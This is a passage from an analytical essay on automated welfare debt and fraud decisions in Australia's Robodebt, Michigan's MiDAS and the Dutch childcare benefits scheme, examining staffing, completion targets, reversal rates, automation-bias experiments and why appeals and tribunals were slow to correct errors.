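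Australian recipients had already provided evidence of their income by declaring it each fortnight, when their payslips were recent. The department had some reason to question these declarations, since anyone concealing earnings would have made a false one. But a declaration at least concerned the right fortnight. The tax record was a reason to check it, and payroll records could have settled the matter. As a fallback, the department replaced the declaration with an average that it had reason to distrust. *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, an article on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, reports that pilot testing had found errors in 95 per cent of cases, most of which overstated the debt. Some of those errors may have been small, because even slightly irregular earnings will differ from their average.

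The department could also obtain the evidence itself, by compelling employers to produce records that a former employee could only request. Amato's employer answered the department in seven days, but it was still trading, and one case does not prove that most employers would have been as quick.

If an employer had closed and neither side could obtain the records, there is a strong case that the department should have borne the loss, because it had waited up to five years to ask and had told people they could stop keeping payslips after six months. There was no time limit on recovering these debts. Joel Townsend of Monash University's law clinics said in the Law Society Journal that when disadvantaged people have to disprove something to the government, many will be unable to.

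The best objection is that contacting employers about hundreds of thousands of discrepancies would have taken a great deal of staff time, and some of the debts would have been smaller than the cost of checking them. But that is a reason to pursue fewer debts, starting with the largest and most likely, as the department did before 2015. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knew how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

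The argument about evidence is even weaker for the other two agencies. If claimants alone knew what they had intended, Michigan's agency had good reason to tell them what it suspected and make sure they received its question. Dutch parents often had the contract or bank statement that would have settled their case, but they needed a caseworker to tell them which document to send.

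## Staff numbers, targets and the time left for each case

Asking an employer for payroll records, or telling a parent which document is missing, takes staff time. Australia's Department of Human Services had never had enough officers to investigate most discrepancies, and it designed Robodebt to pursue them without hiring more. Michigan's unemployment agency cut staff at about the time it launched MiDAS. In the Netherlands, the number of available caseworkers limited how many of the model's selections the benefits office could check.

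### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australian compliance officers used to review about 20,000 cases a year, so the 866,857 reviews planned under Robodebt would have taken them about 43 years. In September 2016 the department began sending letters to start 20,000 cases a week, enough to start all the planned reviews in about 43 weeks.

How little time this left for each case depends on how long a review used to take. Suppose it took five hours to read the file, talk to the recipient and go through the employer's records. (The five hours is an assumption.) If the number of officers stays the same, the time available for each case is:

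**Time per case** = 5 hours × (20,000 ÷ new number of cases a year)

| Pace | Cases a year | Increase | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | 20,000 | None | 5 hours |
| Planned reviews spread over five years | About 173,000 | 8.7 times | About 35 minutes |
| 20,000 letters a week | 1,040,000 | 52 times | About 6 minutes |

Six minutes would have been enough time for an officer to glance at the file, but not to have a proper conversation with the recipient. Even 35 minutes would have been too short for many cases. Mr J's phone call about a debt of A$92.28 lasted 47 minutes, and he still received the debt notice.

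Six minutes is a rough estimate of the time officers would have had for each case if the department had kept the same staff and assigned an officer to every case. In practice, the software dealt with most cases alone, which left officers more time for the few that reached them. A rule requiring human review would have produced little more than a signature unless the department had also sent fewer letters or hired many more people.

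The new cases were also less likely than the old ones to contain a real debt. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, officers' earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the money that recipients owed for the years in question. The new cases therefore needed at least as much care.

### The savings and the missing phone number

The pressure to handle more cases came before the software. By 2014, managers in the department's compliance branch were under increasing pressure to do more reviews, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In June that year the branch proposed using averaged tax data more widely. It suggested promoting this as a way to relieve the burden on third parties, such as the employers whom officers had been asking for records, though it would also have spared the department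 the work of requesting them.

The proposal to ministers put the gross savings from the 866,857 reviews at A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review, including those that would find no debt. These savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters.

A rough calculation suggests answering the phone would have been cheap by comparison. In the 2015 pilots, about 40 per cent of people made contact. If the same share of the 20,000 people sent letters each week had needed one half-hour call each, officers would have spent 4,000 hours a week on the phone, the work of about 107 full-time staff. At an assumed A$100,000 each, including overheads, they would have cost about A$11 million a year. The real cost would have been higher because many people would have needed more than one call.

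The department could even have afforded a full review of every case if its savings estimate had been right. At five hours each, 866,857 reviews would have taken about 4.3 million hours, roughly the work of 510 officers for five years. They would have cost about A$255 million, less than a quarter of the projected savings. At ten hours each, they would have cost about A$510 million, still less than half of the projected savings.

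But the estimate was far too high, because the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Careful reviews would have exposed this early, because officers would have closed many cases without finding much money.

The Attorney-General's Department's summary gives the final figures for the whole scheme, including later expansions that covered more years of tax data:

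| Robodebt, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | A$4,772 million |
| Estimated savings delivered | A$406 million |
| Estimated cost, including closing the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost | A$565 million |

The scheme delivered less than 9 per cent of the savings the government had counted on. The costs include suspending and winding back the scheme, so they do not show what a lawful version would have cost to run, but they weaken the argument that the government could not afford careful review.

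Ministers had little time to examine the estimate. On 20 February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, authorised the department to develop the proposal. Cabinet's spending review committee approved it 33 days later, in a budget for which Morrison's portfolio had put forward 51 proposals, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Some officials involved in the design did not think the proposal was ready.

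Once the savings were in the budget, they became a reason not to slow Robodebt down. Karen Harfield, the department's general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that she learned by about September 2016 that averaging was affecting more people than intended. She said budget targets for more reviews made senior staff resist an overhaul, The New Daily reported in *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022). By the end of 2016, the government had approved an expansion whose savings contributed to its plan for a balanced budget.

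The Commission similarly concluded that the people running the scheme measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, according to extracts published by Self Employed Australia. Neither measure could have revealed that the scheme was failing, because a false debt counted as a completed review and, unless someone later overturned it, as a saving. Managers' reports to the minister in 2016 described record numbers of reviews but omitted staff concerns and system faults.

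### Temporary staff

The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of people to answer enquiries. The department relied increasingly on short-term contracts, and in 2018 it began using labour hire companies, which employ workers and supply them to other organisations. Renée Leon, who became the department's secretary in September 2017, explained that the government had given up on the idea that people would complete almost all reviews online, but did not want to employ more public servants to talk to them.

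The scheme had therefore lost much of the saving on staff that had justified it. The Royal Commission cited the cost of these workers as one reason the promised savings could no longer be achieved.

Adding staff did not necessarily improve review. Frontline workers told the Commission that they had not had enough training and felt at risk of making wrong decisions or giving recipients wrong advice. The Commission cautioned that their experience might not have been universal, but permanent staff described similar problems. Luke Baker, who re-examined decisions as an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, said that staff had received no training in reviewing debts based on averaging, as reported in InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). The debt team used to explain each debt, but under Robodebt this explanation was missing.

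Extra colleagues would not have helped an officer in Baker's position, who could have had all day for a case and still not known how the department had arrived at the figure. Training and a proper explanation would have helped.

The department's instructions also limited what the new workers could achieve. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department still used averaging to calculate between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. It had far more people available to talk to recipients and could have spent some of the extra hours asking employers for payroll records, but it did not routinely do so.

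### Completion targets for officers

Several former officers said they had to finish a fixed number of cases. YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme* retells another outlet's interviews with six compliance officers who had worked on contract. One said team leaders wanted each person to raise at least 15 debts a week. Another described the target as three "finalisations" a day, or 15 a week, and said managers read out individual results at daily meetings. According to the officers, people who fell short had to retrain or lost their jobs.

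The target's effect on officers depends on whether it counted debts or finalisations. If it counted debts, an officer who found that someone owed nothing would have been no closer to meeting it. If it counted finalisations, clearing the person would have helped as much as raising a debt, provided it took no longer.

In a 37.5-hour week, 15 finalisations leave two and a half hours for each, including phone calls, notes and meetings. This is much longer than six minutes, but half the time assumed above for an old-style review. Under the instructions that applied in Deanna Amato's case, an officer could finish a case after two unanswered phone calls by applying the averaged figure. Looking for payslips or waiting for an employer to reply would have taken days. A target for finalisations would therefore have rewarded officers for choosing the default decision, even if nobody had told them to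 raise more debts.

The officers' accounts suggest that this pressure affected how closely they examined cases. One said that when figures didn't add up, she took them to her team leader, but she believed that colleagues who needed the job would decide a case "looks okay" and send it off. Another said she had failed quality checks because her calls were too long and she was too empathetic. A third said officers had 40 seconds between calls to write their notes.

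The department denied setting such targets. Its spokesman, Hank Jongen, said staff did not have to finalise "a prescribed number of reviews each week". A photograph from one of its Melbourne offices showed a whiteboard with officers' names, the number of cases they had closed and how long they had taken, but Jongen said the numbers were not debt targets. He also said labour hire companies started performance plans for employees who did not meet expectations.

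In November 2019, Crikey (2019) reported on a job advertisement from the recruitment company Chandler Macleod for work assessing health and welfare payments. Applicants had to be able to "work towards and reach daily KPI's and targets". The company would not confirm that the job was at the department, but the advertisement was almost identical to another that named the department.

These accounts can be reconciled, since the department may have had no formal rule about 15 cases a week while its team leaders and labour hire companies enforced one. The photograph and the advertisement support the officers' general claim that managers counted completed cases and expected a certain number. They do not show that the target was 15, applied in every office or counted only debts. The officers were also describing the later versions of the scheme, so their evidence does not explain the debts that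 software raised by itself in 2016.

### Michigan's staff cuts

Michigan sought bids for a new unemployment system in 2010 mainly to "reduce the costs of operations", according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan. The state planned to do this by detecting fraud and streamlining claims. In 2013, the year MiDAS went live, Governor Rick Snyder signed a budget that cut more than 500 of the state unemployment agency's staff.

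Press accounts often say that the agency lost about a third of its workforce, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Bridge Michigan reports a cut of more than 500 positions but gives no earlier total, and a cut of 500 would be a third only if the agency had employed about 1,500 people. The figure does not come directly from a budget document or audit, and it does not distinguish layoffs from positions that were already vacant.

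The agency's reasons for cutting these jobs are also uncertain. The timing and the stated aim of lower operating costs suggest that the state expected MiDAS to replace some staff. But Carr notes that unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 percent in the recession, and it had fallen considerably by 2013. With fewer claims to process, the agency would probably have shrunk even without new software.

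The loss of examiners probably does not explain why the agency automated fraud decisions. The state had asked for a system that could decide cases without staff before it hired FAST Enterprises in 2011, and the budget that cut the examiners' jobs came two years after that. Earlier state spending cuts may have influenced the request. Carr describes $3 billion in cuts between 2009 and 2011 but does not say how many of the unemployment agency's staff they affected.

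The agency could probably have found enough people to review the automated fraud findings. Its final count included 40,195 findings that software had resolved. If an examiner had spent five hours on each, the work would have taken about 200,000 hours. That is about 65 full-time examiners over the 22 months of automatic decisions, or roughly an eighth of the jobs the state cut. The count leaves out findings that claimants had appealed, so the true workload would have been somewhat larger. Many of the people who left may also have done other work and would have needed training.

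It is hard to blame the absence of review on a lack of money alone, because by this estimate the agency would have had to keep perhaps one in eight of the posts it cut to review cases. From August 2015 it allowed only trained staff to make findings of fraud, which suggests that the smaller workforce could do at least some of this work.

Auditors had estimated that the agency missed between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years, which gave officials an idea of how much stricter enforcement might bring in. The state's bid request, as Bridge Michigan describes it, contained no promise of a particular saving. MiDAS cost $52 million. According to a 2015 state report, the agency recovered $63 million in its first quarter using the system, up from $31 million the quarter before.

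These figures included both money that claimants owed and money the agency had taken wrongly, and they would have made MiDAS look like a success almost immediately. In 2017 the state had to refund nearly $21 million to people it had falsely accused.

Automation also created work for the staff who remained. Steve Gray, who became the agency's director in 2019, said MiDAS flagged too many issues, which employees then had to investigate, and that this led to many more phone calls. When the pandemic began in 2020, the agency resolved only 20 percent of one group of eligibility disputes within three weeks, compared with 74 percent over the previous five years. The surge in new claims must explain much of this delay, but a system that flags many harmless cases also requires more officers to review them, even if the agency bought it to reduce staff.

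### Dutch caseworkers and the business case

Between 2014 and 2019, Dutch caseworkers handled about 4,300 childcare cases a year selected by the model, while more than half a million households received the benefit. The model therefore did not overwhelm caseworkers, whereas the Australian software would have overwhelmed officers if they had had to look at every case.

A shortage of caseworkers explains why some checks took months and new applicants waited for their money. It is a weaker explanation for why caseworkers so often sent no reminder about missing documents, since a reminder is a standard letter that takes a few minutes. The caseworkers also had other work, including fraud investigations and people on the supervision list, but the office could have sent reminders automatically.

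The link between workload and poor review is clearer in debt collection, where the office used its €3,000 threshold to get through requests for payment plans faster. Staff could compare an amount with the threshold in seconds, but to find out whether a parent had meant to cheat, they would have had to read the file and probably speak to the parent. The office saved this time by leaving out the question of intent, which most needed a person's judgement.

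Under the Dutch government's business case for additional fraud work, the benefits that officials stopped or recovered also had to cover the cost of the extra staff. Such a requirement makes severe rules financially attractive, although it can also discourage pointless checks, because an agency that spends more on investigations than it recovers may be pursuing the wrong cases.

Suppose a check costs €500 in staff time, and a caseworker finds that the low-income family in the earlier example paid €100 too little towards its childcare. If repayment were proportional to the shortfall, the family would repay €96 and the office would lose €404 on the check. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the office would demand €14,400, almost 29 times the cost of the check. An office that had to cover its costs would have found that much harder under milder rules.

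This gives officials a motive, but it is weak evidence that the business case caused the harsh decisions. Caseworkers would have applied the all-or-nothing rule whether or not their work had to pay for itself, because the office believed the law required it. The business case more plausibly affected how many investigations the office started and how willing its managers were to question a rule that brought in so much money.

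## What staff involvement changed: re-examined cases and experiments

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its MiDAS fraud findings, which allows a rare comparison between cases that software decided alone and cases that staff also handled. By August 2017 it had re-examined 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. According to its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, it reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that software had resolved and 44 percent of the 22,589 that software had started and then referred to an investigator.

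In these figures, the apparent error rate was roughly half as high when staff were involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference, because staff and software dealt with different kinds of cases. A reversal also did not always mean that the agency had accused an innocent person. Still, the agency withdrew more than four in ten of the fraud findings that its own staff had handled.

### What the 44 percent leaves open

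The agency did not choose at random which cases went to staff. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as ones that had later involved contact with the claimant. The software often found fraud because a claimant had not returned the questionnaire. Claimants who had replied were therefore probably much more common in the staff group, although an examiner found fraud against Michelle Davison without hearing from her.

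This difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose that a fraud finding is wrong 90 percent of the time if the claimant has not replied and 40 percent of the time if they have, whoever makes it. (These rates are invented.) If non-repliers account for 90 percent of the software's findings and 8 percent of the staff's, the error rates are:

**Software** = 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 40% = 85%

**Staff** = 0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × 40% = 44%

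In this example, staff contribute nothing. They have a lower error rate because they received better information.

Staff could have cleared many innocent people and still produced the same 44 percent. Suppose they receive 100 flagged cases, and 85 of the people are innocent of fraud. They clear 73 of the 85 but find fraud against the other 12, as well as against the 15 who committed it. A later review would reverse 12 of their 27 findings, or 44 percent. The 73 people they cleared would not appear in the review, because it covered only findings of fraud.

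We can't tell these possibilities apart without knowing how many flagged people the staff had cleared, and the agency did not give that number with its final results. Cases from after August 2015, when the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions, might offer another comparison, but lawyers disputed whether people were reviewing every case by then. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

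### Staff repeated the system's error

Interim figures from May 2017 better indicate what the staff had missed. By then the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent. It published the reasons for the reversals as percentages, from which the approximate number of cases for each reason can be calculated.

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases |
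|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | 4,948 |
| Reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information had arrived after the original decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | 344 |
| The hearing system had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

In about a third of all re-examined staff cases, the finding rested on wages that the agency had spread evenly over a quarter, the same error that the software made. Staff did not correct it and had little reason to think they should, because averaging was the agency's accepted practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it.

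Many of the other reversals depended on ordinary inquiries. In roughly 1,000 cases, reviewers changed the result after reaching the claimant. Some of those people may have been unreachable in 2014, but others might have explained themselves if an examiner had phoned before finding fraud.

Excluding the cases they reversed because of averaging, reviewers reversed about 1,924 of the remaining 9,506, or 20 percent. That is probably closer to the rate of case-specific errors. The agency published no similar breakdown for the software's findings, so the two groups cannot be compared with averaging cases excluded.

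### A reversal was not always an acquittal

The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it said employers were often slow to cooperate. Some claimants whose findings it reversed may therefore have hidden their earnings. In these averaged-wage cases, the reversal rate measures how often the agency lacked the evidence to accuse someone, not how often claimants were honest. The rate is still a serious criticism of the agency, which had to prove fraud before imposing a penalty.

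According to the August statement, most of the reversals in the full review involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This is consistent with the prominence of averaging in the May figures, though those figures cover only cases with staff involvement, which made up less than a quarter of all the reversals in the final count.

Terri Sims of Kalamazoo had received about $6,800 in benefits when the agency accused her of fraud and demanded about $27,000. Staff later decided that she had not committed fraud, but the agency still wanted the $6,800 back because of a dispute over why she had left her job. Her case could therefore count as a false accusation of fraud and still end in a debt. FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* reported that she was appealing.

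The agency was also reviewing its own work, under pressure from Congressman Sander Levin and with stricter rules than it had first used. An independent reviewer might have reversed more findings or fewer. The review still shows how many of its old findings the agency would no longer defend.

### Why the error rate ranges from 69 to 93 percent

Sources give several different error rates for MiDAS, mostly because some apply a percentage to cases it did not cover.

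The 93 percent figure comes from an early review of 22,427 findings that software had made alone. The agency overturned 20,965 of them and upheld 1,462 (Associated Press, 2017). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the agency had not yet finished re-examining those that involved staff, but Michigan Public applied the rate to the state's unemployment fraud findings in general in the headline of *State review*.

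The 85 percent figure covers the larger group of 40,195 software findings in the final count. If that group includes all the cases from the early review, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the other 17,768. The agency may have reviewed the weakest findings first or changed how it classified cases. The total under review also grew, from roughly 50,000 in May 2017 to 62,784 in August, so the final group may not include all the early cases.

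The overall reversal rate is 69.97 percent (43,928 of 62,784). MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gave it as 69 percent in the text, while WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) rounded it to 70 percent.

The 92 percent figure is the least reliable. Michigan's auditor general found that only 8 percent of appeals against computer-determined fraud ended with the finding affirmed. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported this as a "92% error rate". But according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*, 64 percent of the appeals ended in a reversal or dismissal, and in 22 percent the agency had to look at the case again, which does not settle whether the finding was wrong.

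The agency also took back about 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge. When its staff had reviewed 7,328 of them, they had affirmed fraud in 582. The share in which they did not affirm fraud was 92 percent, coincidentally the same as in the other group. FOX 17 also quoted the agency as saying that new information explained some of the changes.

People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so neither version of the 92 percent describes MiDAS findings as a whole. Judges also sided with the agency in only 21 percent of appeals that had nothing to do with fraud, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The rate for the computer's fraud findings was lower still, at 8 percent, but the agency would have lost most of its appeals even without those findings.

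| Figure | Cases covered | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 findings by software alone | Reversals in the agency's early review |
| 92% | Appeals against computer-determined fraud | Every outcome except a finding upheld |
| 92% | 7,328 cases withdrawn from the appeal queue | Cases that staff did not affirm as fraud |
| 85% | 40,195 findings that software resolved | Reversals in the final review |
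| 44% | 22,589 findings that also went to staff | Reversals in the final review |
| 69% or 70% | All 62,784 findings without an appeal | Reversals in the final review |

The best single figure is 85 percent for fraud findings made without human review and 70 percent for MiDAS as a whole. Both figures exclude the 4,955 cases that the appeals process had already resolved.

### Do people defer to a computer's advice?

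Michigan's figures cannot be used to separate the effect of having a person involved from the effects of the rules and the choice of cases. Experiments can isolate this effect because researchers randomly assign advice to participants and know whether the advice is right. Many of these experiments test for automation bias, or too much trust in a computer's output.

The work closest to the Dutch case is by the public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. In their first study, 605 people in the Netherlands assessed teachers' performance using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the study found no automation bias.

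A second study, with 904 participants, produced the same result. It also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

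The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to check, because there was no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence in these studies therefore comes from the general public.

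A related experiment did find selective trust among officials. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed Dutch police officers a mock predictive policing system, varying whether its recommendation matched the officers' professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with what they already thought, and the explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might catch a faulty recommendation that seems odd to them, but would be poor at catching one that confirms a prejudice.

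Other recent experiments suggest that people often resist a computer's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, a mistake researchers call algorithm aversion. But the experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem because a system has failed to point it out.

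In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In another 29, the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake. On this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although the researchers had too little usable data for a firm statistical test.

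### The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers, mainly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy.

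First, 528 people did sums and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. AI models were then trained on the results. A "generic" model could use people's gender and nationality, while a "fair" one could not. The professionals each picked one person from each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, as if hiring or lending. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from the fair model and some had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how a person they picked had performed.

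The participants did not follow either model closely. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55 percent of the time, even when there was a large gap between the two applicants' grades. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

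Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They tended to favour women when deciding without AI, but their choices turned against women when they had advice from the generic model, which strongly preferred men. Advice can evidently shift the overall pattern of decisions even if reviewers often ignore it.

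The researchers concluded that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their statistical results are less damning than that sounds, because a participant's stated preference for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, influenced choices about as much with the fair AI as without AI.

The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but their answers may be more relevant to benefits offices than the hiring choices were. Participants in the experiment could reject the AI's advice without a manager objecting, whereas a Robodebt officer who refused to average someone's income would have been disobeying the department.

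### When reviewers catch mistakes

The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on the task and who does it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the decisions and wanted to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their jobs found weaker effects or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly.

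Completion targets like those that Robodebt's contract officers described give a benefits officer the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task. Benefits officers may therefore not have resembled the experts, even though they were experienced in their work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. This supports the main worry about CSG's proposal to require a manager's approval before Michigan's examiners can override the software.

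In the tumour experiment, experts abandoned correct answers at about the same rate with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Rushed officers might likewise accept no more wrong debts than others but let larger errors through. This is only a possibility, because estimating cells on a slide, unlike reviewing a debt, does not involve phone calls or missing payslips.

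Some errors are also harder to see than others. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how well people identified the legal provision that applied to illegal online content when they had AI help that was sometimes wrong. They did much better when the AI's answer was obviously wrong than when it was nearly right. An averaged income figure resembles a nearly right answer, since the annual total is often correct and only its distribution over the year is wrong.

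The same experiment found that people caught more errors with "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional system that explains its own recommendation. So the way a system presents a case can help a reviewer, if the reviewer has evidence to consider.

The most encouraging result concerns default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a claim. These closely resemble the default decisions in all three benefits schemes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited the documents as it helped people check whether debt-collection cases met the legal requirements. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and people spent over 25 percent less time on each requirement.

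With the assistant's help, reviewers made 48 percent fewer errors about the debtor's address. A similar check could have drawn an examiner's attention to Davison's returned letter, but it would have helped her only if the examiner could delay the decision and write to her again. Reviewers in the experiment only had to check the requirements, whereas Michigan's rule required examiners to treat a failure to reply as fraud.

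### Psychology or working conditions?

Automation bias could only explain what happened when officers had a case in front of them and were free to disagree.

Few of the known cases meet that description. Officers did not see most of the cases in Robodebt's online phase, and they did not decide the findings that Michigan's software resolved. The officials who did decide cases deferred mostly to their employers' rules, if they deferred to anything.

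The Michigan review also suggests that changing the instructions changed a great many decisions. The agency's staff reached very different conclusions about the same cases once it had stopped accepting averaged wages as proof of fraud and expected them to contact people. They are unlikely to have simply become more sceptical of computers in the meantime. Political pressure and fresh information also played a part, however, so the review does not isolate the effect of the instructions.

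The cases of Ms H and Deanna Amato give more support to the psychological explanation. In both, Centrelink officers missed evidence in the department's own records, which looks like the inattention that automation bias can produce. But compliance officers said they had instructions not to consider earlier evidence, and a hurried officer can miss a document even without trusting the computer.

In the Netherlands, prejudice is a stronger psychological explanation than deference. Officials there searched for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants on their own initiative. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second study suggests how a risk flag could add to such suspicions, since people more readily believe bad news about a group they already distrust. Caseworkers may have reacted this way to cases headed "high risk", although the office's own comparison showed no sign that they treated the model's cases more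 harshly.

Interviews with front-line officials elsewhere also suggest that blind deference is unusual. Snow found in *From satisficing to artificing* that most officials combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, some ignored it and few simply deferred to it. But officials may not recognise their own deference, so interviews are weaker evidence on this point than experiments.

Working conditions explain the three cases better, but the two explanations overlap. If clearing someone takes an hour and confirming a debt takes a minute, a tired officer may persuade themselves that the debt looks right. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) makes a similar point about Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits. Its entry in a public algorithm register stresses that a caseworker has the final say, but that protects people only if the caseworker can recognise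 the tool's errors and feels free to reject its output.

A benefits agency could measure how much each explanation matters. It could add test cases with known errors to its officers' ordinary work, and randomly vary how much time they had and whether they needed a manager's approval to clear someone. If officers still missed obvious errors with enough time and the freedom to disagree, training them to question the computer would make sense. If they caught the errors only when they had that time and freedom, the agency would do better to change its procedures.

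## Why appeals, ombudsmen and courts were slow to correct the errors

When a reviewing officer missed an error, or no officer looked at the case, the accused person could still appeal, complain to an ombudsman or go to court. In Australia and Michigan, people who appealed often won. Australian tribunal members were setting aside averaged debts by 2016, and the Michigan computer's fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. But both agencies treated each lost appeal as a dispute with one person and went on making the same kind of decision about everyone else. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court for years approved the rule that was ruining parents.

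### Australian tribunal rulings

An Australian recipient could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could reconsider the facts and replace the department's decision. Cases began in the lower of its two tiers, which heard them in private and did not publish its rulings. If either side appealed, the case would become public.

Few people got as far as appealing a Robodebt debt. To challenge one, they had to work out how it had arisen, which the department's documents made almost impossible. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the Royal Commission that in handling complaints about debts, the department appeared to be "circumventing proper administrative process", which left people without the option to appeal, according to The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman*.

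On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, set aside a debt because averaged tax data could not prove that the person owed anything. He directed the Department of Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, using its legal powers to obtain them. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Royal Commission's report, a Human Services lawyer concluded that Carney had made no legal error and that there were no grounds for appeal. A second lawyer agreed.

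The department did not appeal, and continued to average other people's income. Carney ruled against it four more times that year. His appointment ended in September 2017, after almost 40 years of service, but Commissioner Holmes did not find enough evidence to infer that ending it was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which tribunal members rejected debts because of averaging and 114 in which they accepted the method, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, gave the first figure as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The government refunded about 381,000 people, so the tribunal decided at most about one case for every 700 people refunded.

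Losing these cases also cost the department little. The average refund was about A$1,960, so losing all 431 would have cost about A$840,000, compared with the A$746 million it eventually had to refund. Appealing was much riskier, because a public ruling against averaging could have ended the whole scheme.

Social security law required officials to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The department could not reasonably be expected to change its policy after every loss, because a first-tier ruling decided only one case and some members had accepted averaging. But it could have appealed to settle the disagreement, and Holmes found that the members who accepted averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful.

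The department made the disagreement harder to resolve by not telling tribunal members about earlier rulings against it or its decision not to appeal them. Members had to consider the same question again without knowing how their colleagues had answered it. The department then treated their different answers as a reason to continue.

The rulings had little effect on the people in the department who could have changed the policy. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She sent summaries of tribunal cases to the chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, though Musolino later accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues they raised. In March 2018 the department's new secretary, Renée Leon, asked Musolino about one of Carney's decisions: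 "Did we make an error?" Musolino told her they had not.

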